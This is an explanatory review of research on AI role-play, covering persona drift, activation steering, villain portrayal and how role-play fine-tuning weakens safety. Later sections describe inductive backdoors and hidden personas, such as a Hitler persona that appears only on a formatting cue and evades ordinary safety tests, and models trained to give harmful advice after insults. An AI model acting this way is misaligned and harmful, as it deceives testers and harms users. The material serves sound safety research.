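The return to the default assistant's voice is the failure with the most evidence. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight characters, including HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. An LLM judge's scores for the characters' knowledge, style and consistency fell as the conversations went on. The characters' Big Five personality scores also moved towards those of the same model with no role. A program that looks for distinctive groups of words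 found 41 per cent fewer differences between the characters and the default assistant at the end than at the start. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

### Measuring drift

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask the model the same probe question before the conversation and again at turn t, then compare the answers:

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ is the answer to the probe question before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is an embedding model, like the one ChatHaruhi uses to select scenes. Drift starts at 0 and grows as the answers diverge. The developer should ask the probe question in a copy of the conversation, so that the question and its answer do not affect later turns.

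Suppose the probe for Wren is "What are regulations for?" and the embedding model returns vectors of length 1 with only three numbers, where real ones have hundreds or thousands. Because the vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. At turn 20, it is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.48 + 0 × 0.64 ≈ 0.77.

| Turn | Wren's answer (invented) | Vector | Similarity to the first answer | Drift |
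|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | "For days when nobody's drowning." | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | "For fair weather." | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 20 | "They keep a crew safe, most days." | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 40 | "Regulations provide an important framework, but every situation is different." | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A high drift score can be appropriate. If the probe is "Do you trust Rook?", Wren's answer ought to change when the conversation reaches the scene with the falsified log. A low score can also come from a poor imitation, since a model that repeats one catchphrase whatever has happened has a drift of zero. The developer should therefore write down the answer Wren ought to give at each stage of the story and compare the model's answer with that.

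Some variation is also due to chance. Asking the probe question several times before the conversation starts shows how much the answers differ without drift. The measure gives the distance from the first answer but not the direction of the change, so it helps to compute the similarity to the default assistant's answer as well.

Probes can also miss drift. According to earlier research cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a model can still describe its persona correctly when asked, while its behaviour in open conversation moves away from that persona.

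### Does the model stop attending to the profile?

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in French or to be very happy. The researchers wrote 100 such prompts, each with a probe question and a short program to score the answer. Over 200 conversations, the models followed their own prompts markedly less within eight rounds. They also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which they could only pick up from its replies. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompts.

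Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt was fading. For each new token, an attention head, one of the many units that draw on earlier text, divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far. The system prompt's share is

π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

where s is the number of tokens in the system prompt and αᵢ is the weight on token i. If the head spread its weight evenly, the share would be s/t. A 600-token profile of Wren would get 60 per cent of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 6 per cent in one of 10,000.

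In one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This suggests that the other speaker's text matters more than length alone. Li and colleagues call fading attention a hypothesis about the cause of drift, because they showed only that the two occur together. They also found that raising attention to the system prompt, with a method they call split-softmax, made models follow it for longer. At the same level of stability, this method reduced general performance less than two other remedies did.

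Newer work makes it unlikely that fading attention is the whole explanation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared interviews, in which the user asks the character about itself, with conversations based on real users' requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The characters faded faster in the second kind, even after the researchers controlled for length. No conversation filled more than three quarters of the model's context window, so the profile was always available. The researchers still think the growing text may dilute the profile's influence. But a request for a recipe also prompts the model to answer in its usual assistant style, and each such answer becomes an example for the next.

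In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from that of content more directly, though they studied the default assistant and not an assigned character. They asked models unrelated questions, such as what their favourite programming language was, after real sessions in which people had used AI coding tools for hours, and after meaningless filler of the same length. After the filler, a model would say it had no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler on a scale of 0 to 3 for sounding like the assistant. The gap was often there at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily.

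The filler was as long as the session, so the difference must come from the content. But the comparison can't rule out an effect of length, because subtracting one score from the other removes any effect they share.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses another explanation, which, like the persona selection model, treats the assistant as a character built from patterns learned in training. In this account, when no human steers the conversation, the model settles into the behaviour that training reinforced most. This would explain which behaviour replaces the character as it fades, whereas fading attention explains only why the profile loses its influence.

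### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant's position among the roles a model can play. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. A judge model filtered out replies in which the model did not play the role. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. Some roles had two vectors, because full and partial performances were averaged separately.

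They got the default assistant's vector in the same way, by asking the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, this leading direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Because the leading direction might mean something else in another model, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a simple difference:

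v = (average for the default assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

The vector v points in much the same direction as the leading component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer. Projecting a reply's activations onto v measures how assistant-like the reply is. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end of v, the models took on roles more fully, and Qwen's replies included an invented birthplace and years of work experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

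The researchers then tracked the projection through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models had no system prompt. They stayed near the assistant's end when the user wanted help with coding or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. These kinds of message had the clearest effects:

| Kept the model close to the assistant | Moved it away |
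|---|---|
| Small, well-defined tasks | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional and vulnerable disclosures |

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before, although the user's message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

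To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues use "activation capping", which changes the activations h only when their projection onto v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Applying the formula in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies to prompts that use a role to get round safety training by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of general ability. Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50 per cent in its summary for general readers.

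In all these long conversations the model started as the assistant. None started with it playing Wren, so any conclusion about her is an inference. If the same messages have the same effect on an assigned character, a practical question about splicing rope should pull the model back towards the assistant, and a question about Wren's brother should not. That would fit the finding that characters fade faster when users set them tasks.

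The axis would still be a poor test of whether the model is playing Wren. It measures only how assistant-like a reply is, and very different characters can have the same score. An angel and a demon, for example, were about equally far from the assistant. The model could go from playing Wren to playing Rook without any change in the score.

Capping would also make the sea captain harder to keep up, because it sets a minimum for how assistant-like the model must be. Changing the formula to set a maximum instead might stop the model from drifting back toward the assistant. But nobody in this study tried that on an assigned character, and a maximum set too low might make the model sound like a mystic instead of a sea captain.

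### When the profile leaves the system prompt

A character can also disappear because of a software fault. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an AI agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Paul received regular automated messages, called heartbeats, that prompted it to check for tasks. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user said hello and the agent referred to Paul as somebody else.

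The model lost the persona because the software put Paul's description in the system prompt only when a session started. When the session resumed, the whole conversation was still there, but the description was missing. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats caused the loss, but could not reproduce the failure that way.

This made it possible to test what each of them contributes. In these experiments, a failure could be treating Paul as another person, failing to recognise the user's chat channel, or including the heartbeat's standard acknowledgement in a reply to the user:

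| Persona in the system prompt | Conversation before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| On the first turn only | A human exchange rich in Paul's persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as another person |
| Missing, then restored for the test | Heartbeats | 10 of 10 recovered |

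All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and additional heartbeats did not make failure more likely. This pattern is hard to explain as a slow loss of attention. A conversation with enough of Paul in it could sustain the persona for a while, but one impersonal message was enough to bring back the default identity.

Some agents also lost the character without showing it. When the user contradicted the agent, it returned to normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions. But when Fraile Navarro then asked who was speaking, only one of 18 apparently recovered agents answered as Paul, while all 17 agents whose system prompt still had the persona did. The 18 include sessions from a repeat of the experiment. Fraile Navarro revised the categories for these answers after the people and models sorting them disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

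The study covers only one model and one software system. When Paul's description was missing, the system prompt still contained the software's own instructions, which presented the model as a coding assistant. These instructions conflicted with the persona, which might last longer with an empty system prompt. In *ANIMASK*, characters without their persona text faded gradually over the story.

The model may lose the character of Captain Wren when a user returns to yesterday's conversation. If the service has dropped her profile, the model may still copy her short sentences from the history. The loss may then go unnoticed until Hale asks who commands the station and the model replies that Captain Wren is a character from the earlier scene.

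### The assistant inside the character

The default identity may return so easily because it never fully disappears. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for traces of the assistant in the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few "features" from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour.

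Researchers compared a model acting as the default assistant, playing one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story about a character. Internal features linked to the assistant's habits stayed active when the model played a persona. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 per cent of each persona's replies. In stories, the features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost always inactive, apart from one in an early layer.

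The researchers tested what a feature does by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it. Four features, when strengthened, made the assistant interrupt and comment on how it would play the persona. Three of them did so even after the persona had spoken. The effect appeared only when the researchers strengthened the feature while the model was processing a new user message.

Two other features seem to help the model speak as a character instead of describing one. Danilov and colleagues call the state linked to them "Immersive Simulation Mode". When they suppressed both features, the model sounded like an assistant trying to portray the character.

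These results support the idea that a chat model asked to be Wren is partly the assistant playing Wren. But the researchers made the assistant return by strongly changing the model's activations. The study therefore shows that the assistant can return within an established persona, but it did not measure how often this happens in a normal conversation. Each persona had only a one-line prompt, and the replies were 50 tokens long. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B, but much larger models may work differently.

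### Reminders and re-anchoring

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of its role. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about school. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

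Some conversations got reminders at three fixed points, and others got one whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its first value. The reminder was either two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, the full profile, or a new instruction about the specific behaviour that had drifted. Each reminder applied to one reply and was then removed from the conversation.

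| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full profile | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full profile | When drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

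The last column covers only the period after reminders could take effect, which is why even the best method ends well below its first score. Sending reminders only when drift appeared had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule, and it used at least as many reminders. The content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing.

The 87 per cent figure may overstate how well the specific correction works. The model that wrote the corrections could see the ratings for each of the 18 symptoms, and those ratings decided the final score. The corrections may therefore have improved the portrayal of the listed symptoms more than the performance as a whole. The personas were also students with a list of symptoms, and a fictional captain has habits that are harder to count.

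The effect of a reminder fades quickly. With the fixed schedule, scores fell about five points between checks when there was no reminder and barely changed when there was one. Part of this difference comes from the steep decline before the first reminder, but the difference still suggests that Wren would need regular reminders throughout a long conversation.

Ding and colleagues got a longer-lasting result with re-anchoring, which inserts one short exchange into the conversation to remind the model of the assistant's identity and show an example of the right kind of answer. This restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models tested, and the effect did not fade over the period measured. However, tests with placebo exchanges suggest that much of the benefit came from the interruption itself. The method also returned models to their default manner, which may be easier than returning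 them to a character. A version for Wren would include a sample exchange in her voice, and a developer should compare it with an unrelated interruption of the same length.

When two models talk to each other, labelling who said each line more clearly can help. Luo and Laban rewrote the conversation for each model to mark every line as its own or its partner's. In conversations between two copies of GPT-4o mini, this lowered drift by 0.02 to 0.04 on the measure above. The larger benefit was a reduction in "echoing", where a model takes over its partner's role. Human checkers found echoing in 82 per cent of these conversations with the ordinary history and in none with the new labels.

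For Wren, the developer should first make sure that her full profile is in the system prompt on every turn, including when a user resumes an old conversation. If she still drifts, the most promising next step is a specific correction, such as "You apologised twice and gave Hale three options. Give him one order, and do not apologise." The correction should account for what has happened in the story. The method that Leins and colleagues tested always steers the persona back to how it behaved at the start, so after Wren discovers the falsified log, it would push her to trust Rook again.

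## Unintended behaviour inside and outside the role

Suppose that "Far Harbour" has a villain, the harbourmaster Silas Crane, who lets boats sink so that he can claim the salvage. A model playing Crane may turn him into a gruff man with a good heart. Fine-tuning on his scenes may also make the model more willing to help with harmful requests, or lead it to give selfish advice when nobody has asked it to play a role. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

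### Villains played too mildly

Jun and colleagues' study of 211 characters found little effect of fame but a larger effect of morality. GPT-4o rated the values in each profile from 1 (very immoral) to 10 (very moral). The researchers classed the 105 characters who scored 5 or less as immoral and the other 106 as moral. These labels matched the majority view of three human annotators for 90 per cent of a sample of 40 profiles.

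All five models scored lower with immoral characters. The difference was 0.20 to 0.35 points out of 5 in *PersonaGym* interviews and 5.89 to 9.22 points out of 100 in *CoSER* scenes. The 9.22 figure, for DeepSeek V3.2, is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by measure gives a difference of only 5.22.

The interview result mostly reflects *PersonaGym*'s provocation task, which rewards mild replies. Samuel and colleagues call this measure toxicity control, and a convincing villain loses points on it by construction. The table shows the immoral characters' scores minus the moral characters' scores, with the last column calculated from the published results:

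| Model | All five measures | Toxicity control | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.35 | −1.88 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.33 | −1.48 | −0.05 |
| Mistral Small | −0.32 | −1.27 | −0.08 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.20 | −1.22 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.29 | −1.32 | −0.02 |

Without toxicity control, the difference almost disappears. The low toxicity scores suggest that the villains were behaving like villains, since a model that made Crane kind would have scored higher. Human raters were told to ignore whether a character's attitudes were admirable, but they still slightly preferred the moral characters, by 0.21 points with one model and 0.13 with another. Only one person rated each character's replies, so these differences are weak evidence.

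The *CoSER* scenes provide better evidence, because that test has no toxicity score. In scenes where at least two of the three characters were immoral, fidelity to the profile was 5 to 11 points lower. Mistral Small, for example, scored 15.78 instead of 27.12. Human raters also scored these scenes lower, giving one model 2.69 instead of 3.19 out of 5 and the other 3.39 instead of 3.63. However, the scenes came from different works with different plots, so some of the villains' scenes may have been harder to write.

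To separate the effect of morality from the choice of characters, Jun and colleagues had a language model rewrite each profile with the opposite values but the same personal details, such as name, age and appearance. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 38.06 to 15.89 when moral characters became immoral, and rose from 29.66 to 33.13 when immoral characters became moral.

The rewritten villains scored far below the original villains, so the rewriting itself probably did some damage. A judge that knows a famous hero, for example, may mark down a cruel version of him. Suppose that immorality costs m points and that rewriting costs c points in either direction:

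- moral to immoral: m + c = 22.17
- immoral to moral: m − c = 3.47

Then m is about 12.8 and c is about 9.4. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3.2 gives 10.8 and 9.1. The assumption of equal damage is crude, but morality still has a substantial effect under it.

The models had the most trouble with a villain's motives. Scores fell most steeply as more characters in a scene had immoral goals and principles, and much less as more had immoral personality traits. A model might therefore make Crane as organised and short-tempered as his profile requires but still have him send the tug.

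### What preference training changes

Jun and colleagues suspected that post-training was partly responsible and compared three saved stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. The first had only supervised fine-tuning. The second also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The third added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

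| Stage | Average, moral | Average, immoral | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.70 | 15.37 | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| After DPO | 25.42 | 17.79 | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.81 | 20.28 | 15.24 | 7.58 |

DPO widened the difference between the averages from 4.33 points to 7.63. (The paper gives the first figure as 4.53, which does not match its averages.) The immoral characters' average still rose because the stories flowed better, but fidelity to the profile fell by almost half, so the average alone would mislead a developer about whether DPO had improved the villains.

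This is good evidence that preference training made this model's villains less faithful, though it covers only one family of models. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because there was already a difference before DPO. Jun and colleagues point out that villains' profiles also contain more conflict, manipulation and harm, which may be harder to portray.

### Amplifying the villain's motives

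Jun and colleagues' remedy, field-aware contrastive decoding, changes how the model chooses each token and needs no training. The model processes the conversation twice, once with the full profile and once with a cleaned profile. To make the cleaned profile, a classifier finds the immoral parts of the original and a program removes them. If too little remains, the program adds back parts that hardly affect how well models play villains. Each possible next token then gets a new score:

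new score = log p_full + α (log p_full − log p_cleaned)

Here p_full and p_cleaned are the token's probabilities with the full and cleaned profiles, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α at 1, the value used in the study, the new probability is proportional to p_full² / p_cleaned. The method therefore favours tokens that the immoral parts of the profile make more likely.

Suppose that a fisherman begs Crane for the harbour tug, and the reply so far is "You'll have". In this invented example, all the other possible words count as one option:

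| Next word | Full profile | Cleaned profile | p_full² / p_cleaned | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "help" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 32% |
| "terms" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Any other | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 14% |

Even with the full profile, the model would usually have Crane offer help. Contrasting the two profiles makes "terms" the most likely word, because greed is the difference between them.

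In scenes with mostly immoral characters, the contrastive method raised fidelity from 6.39 to 14.38 with Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 with Mistral Small. The average for moral characters rose by about two points with Qwen and fell by less than one with Mistral. Simply telling Qwen to stay in character raised the villains' average from 18.88 to only 19.70, compared with 22.57 for the contrastive method, and lowered the moral characters' average.

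The contrastive method also made unsafe content more common. A safety classifier flagged 0.30 per cent of the immoral characters' lines with ordinary Qwen and 0.69 per cent with the contrastive method. With Mistral, the figure rose from 0.22 to 0.50 per cent. Both rates stayed low but more than doubled, even though the characters were talking only to each other. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful villain. The method takes about twice the computation and needs the model's full token probabilities, which services for closed models usually don't provide.

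### Role-play training and refusals

Fine-tuning a model on a character can also weaken its safety training. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, one for each English-speaking character in the *RoleLLM* data. The share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 98.5 per cent to an average of 74.8 per cent, while their role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

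The decline was worse for more villainous characters, but screening out villains would not eliminate it, because it also occurred with other characters. The paper takes its title from Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. In its opening example, a model tuned on Po's lines uses his playful tone to justify helping with something harmful.

Zhao and colleagues then trained three models on ten characters, using both ordinary fine-tuning and a safer method of their own, called SaRFT. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests refused, over three sets of requests:

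| Model | Before training | Ordinary role-play training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 |

The effect depends on the model, including for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. After ordinary training, Llama's refusal rate for these prompts fell from 78.8 to 46.1 per cent, while Qwen's and Gemma's rose slightly from much lower starting points.

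Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, so some of the loss may come from the extra training rather than the characters. But safety declined more for villains, which suggests that the characters also contribute.

SaRFT looks for the examples most likely to do damage. For a question x and a reply y, it computes two scores:

- s_role = log [p_role(y | x) / p_original(y | x)]
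- s_unsafe = log [p_unsafe(y | x) / p_original(y | x)]

All three probabilities come from the same model before training. For p_role, its system prompt contains the character's profile, and for p_unsafe the prompt also tells it to behave unsafely. If s_unsafe is higher than s_role, the method flags the example as risky. In these invented cases, the original model gives each reply a probability of 0.001:

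| Reply | p_role | p_unsafe | s_role | s_unsafe | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren: "We launch." | 0.010 | 0.006 | 2.30 | 1.79 | No |
| Crane: "Let them drown. I've a buyer for the hull." | 0.004 | 0.010 | 1.39 | 2.30 | Yes |

The model still trains on Crane's line, but for flagged examples the training adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of the original model. This is meant to teach it Crane's manner mostly from his safer lines. SaRFT's role-play scores were within 0.3 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning, so the added safety barely affected them. But the scores measure overlap in wording with reference answers, and would hardly change if a villain became milder.

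### How the share of villains matters

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, labelled 21 of the same 95 characters as villains and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mixtures in which villains supplied between 0 and 50 per cent of the dialogue. As the villains' share rose, the model's scores for role knowledge and style improved steadily, but its scores on questions about offensive and biased content fell.

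The safety scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how often the model would write something offensive or help with a harmful request. A third role-play measure, for negative social behaviour, also improved. It partly tests whether the model can act like a villain, so more villain dialogue should raise the score.

Tang and colleagues also report a trade-off between safety and role-play across nine existing models, but this evidence is weak because they convert each model's two scores into shares that add up to 1. A model with a larger share for safety must then have a smaller share for role-play, even if it scores higher than every other model on both.

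Tang and colleagues train the model to write two numbers before each reply, one for role-play quality and one for safety, and these numbers then influence the reply. The numbers in the training data come from two separate scoring models. Extra training examples cover what they call "risk coupling", in which the user's request is close to the villain's own story. The closer it is, the more the training favours a safe reply. According to the paper, the method improved safety with little loss in role-play quality.

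In the same comparison, DPO and two similar methods improved role-play but reduced safety. DPO had made OLMo play villains less faithfully. Preference training can evidently make a model's villains more or less faithful, probably depending on which replies are labelled as preferred in the training data.

The method makes Crane most cautious when the user asks about wrecks and salvage, which is also when he should be most in character. The contrastive method would make him greedier on the same questions. A developer could avoid part of this conflict by specifying what Crane may express and what he may not explain. For example, he can gloat over a wreck and refuse to send the tug without giving usable instructions for causing harm.

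Counting refusals also misses harm that builds up over many conversations. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 *New York Times* report about a 14-year-old boy who became obsessed with an AI character before his suicide, though they note that no definitive evidence directly links the AI to his death. The case also does not show an effect of fine-tuning, but a test of single requests would not have detected this kind of risk. Jun and colleagues' safety check has the same limitation because it judges one line at a time.

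### When a role spreads beyond its prompt

A fine-tuned model can also take on a character when no prompt assigns one. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues published the Terminator experiment, which is cited as evidence for the persona selection model. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 learned the good Terminator's goals but adopted the bad Terminator's goals when a prompt gave the year as 1984.

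Neither the year nor the bad Terminator's goals appeared in the training data, so somebody reading every example would have found only good intentions. Betley and colleagues call this an "inductive backdoor". A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue appears, and the training data normally contains both the cue and the behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to questions about an unnamed person's life and tastes. The answers contained 90 details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but each was harmless and none identified him by itself. The model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, behaving harmfully on unrelated subjects as well.

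The researchers then gave the biographical answers a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary helpful examples, which made up 97 per cent of the data. The model behaved like Hitler only when the format appeared. The persona therefore does not have to affect every conversation, and a test without the format could miss it completely. Some of the experiments also worked on several open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

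But the results are hard to predict. In another experiment, each cue stood for a US president the model should act like, and the researchers tested it on presidents left out of the training data. Some training runs reached perfect accuracy and others failed, although they differed only in their random starting conditions. A developer who trains Wren twice on the same scenes may therefore need to test both versions.

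Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's political answers. A model fine-tuned to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The model's internal features related to Israel in general had become more active, but those related to Israeli food had not.

Betley and colleagues explain these results in terms of probability. In their experiment with archaic bird names, the training answers are very unlikely to come from a modern assistant. They fit a 19th-century speaker, but they fit equally well with someone who talks like the 19th century only when the subject is birds. These invented numbers show how earlier training could decide between the last two:

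| Possible speaker | Weight before fine-tuning | Probability of the training answers | Product | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant | 0.989 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | Almost 0 |
| 19th-century speaker on every subject | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 | 91% |
| 19th-century speaker only on birds | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 9% |

The general 19th-century speaker starts out more probable because the pretraining data contains many people from that century, and probably nobody who sounds like one only when talking about birds. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results, and they say it does not let them predict the effect of training on a new dataset.

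The explanation suggests mixing ordinary answers to prompts without a role into Wren's training data. If she speaks in every training example, the data fits both "the assistant is Wren" and "the assistant plays Wren when the prompt asks for her". The ordinary answers fit only the second, so they should help confine her to prompts that ask for her. However, the Hitler control shows that a mixture can also produce a persona that stays hidden until a cue appears.

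### Traits from characters in stories

In those experiments, the fine-tuning examples were the assistant's own answers. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tests whether the assistant also picks up traits from characters it only writes about. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short third-person stories in which one human character helps another. In some stories, the helper gives good advice until the other character insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone.

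An automated user then asked the model for help in 12 situations that were not in the stories. The table shows how often the model gave harmful advice in ordinary chat:

| Training | Polite user | User who becomes rude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| Harmless stories only | 0% | 0.9% |
| 100 stories with harmful advice, 5,900 without | 0% | 16% |

Only one story in 60 showed the behaviour, and the model never gave harmful advice to a polite user. The rate of harmful advice rose further when a third of the stories showed the behaviour. Kimi-K2.6, an open model, followed the same pattern but sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult even without this training. It seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its earlier safe advice, and gave in. To check whether such agreeableness explained the GPT-4.1 result, the researchers repeated the test with fixed user messages and found a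 similar pattern.

A model can also pick up preferences from a story in which no character mentions them. In another set of stories, the helper always gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration describes body language that suggests pleasure or reluctance. Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66 per cent of the time after stories in which the helper liked spreadsheets, 16 per cent after stories in which the helper disliked them, and 43 per cent after neutral ones. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which were not in the stories.

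Narrated scenes in a role-play dataset could have this effect. If the narrator of "Far Harbour" mentions that Hale's shoulders sink whenever someone hands him the station log, a model trained on the narration might become less likely to choose record-keeping. Training only on the characters' own messages, as *CoSER* does, should reduce this risk, but it would not remove body language written into those messages.

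### Which characters have the most influence

The researchers gave two types of character different harmless quirks to see which type influenced the assistant more. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters began to talk about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained other models with the animals swapped, in case one quirk was easier to learn. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. The difference was smaller when polite people asking for help replaced the dismissive characters, at about 30 per cent for the helpful characters' quirk and 20 per cent for the polite characters'.

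The assistant picks up more quirks from characters who resemble it, which the paper calls the "affinity effect". When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it produced the dismissive characters' quirk instead. Both quirks were therefore in the weights, and the active persona affected which one appeared.

Small details of a character can also affect whether a model adopts its behaviour. In one experiment, the stories were identical except for the name of the university on a helper's mug, sweatshirt or diploma. GPT-4.1 showed the quirk of helpers from elite universities in 49.6 per cent of conversations, and that of helpers from other universities in 21.7 per cent.

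For "Far Harbour", a kindly station doctor who gives bad advice after an insult may therefore be a greater danger to the default assistant than Crane, because the doctor would resemble the assistant much more. A filter that removes villains would also leave the doctor in. Crane's habits would be more likely to appear when a prompt asks for somebody ruthless.

It is unclear how strongly this applies to real scripts. The stories were short and synthetic, and each dataset repeated one pattern many times. Some simple habits persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data, but in a base model, transfer was much weaker when they mixed in text resembling pretraining data.

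### Why the traits spread

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that a model fine-tuned on bad answers misbehaves elsewhere because it has learned a disposition, rather than false information. They fine-tuned two open models on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. The answers were either simply incorrect or showed one of three traits: malice, flattery or confident fabrication.

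Models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no sign of harmful intent on other questions, though their scores on a general knowledge test fell. Models trained on malicious answers showed many more signs of harmful intent while their scores stayed almost unchanged, so they had not become harmful by becoming less capable.

In a further test, the models received harmful requests phrased to suit the trait they had learned. The two models gave usable harmful content in 1 and 0 per cent of cases before training, and in 76 and 81 per cent after training on malicious answers. Other versions learned to show the trait only after a cue, and without the cue they still refused at least 92 per cent of harmful requests. As with the formatted Hitler examples, a model can therefore pass an ordinary safety test with the trait still in its weights.

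The comparison does not establish that one hidden variable controls all this. The malicious answers openly express harmful intent, which is what the main score measures, so they would probably score higher than incorrect advice under most explanations. When a model behaved maliciously, its activations moved along a direction associated with malice, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. Removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears would be a stronger test. Malice carried over to new subjects less strongly than flattery and fabrication did, although most of the paper is about malice.

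Copying surface patterns could explain some of the results in *Story Imprinting*, since a model might learn that mentions of crows follow the word "don't". It can't easily explain why body language in a story changes which task a model chooses, or why the same prompt brings up bees for a polite persona and crows for a dismissive one.

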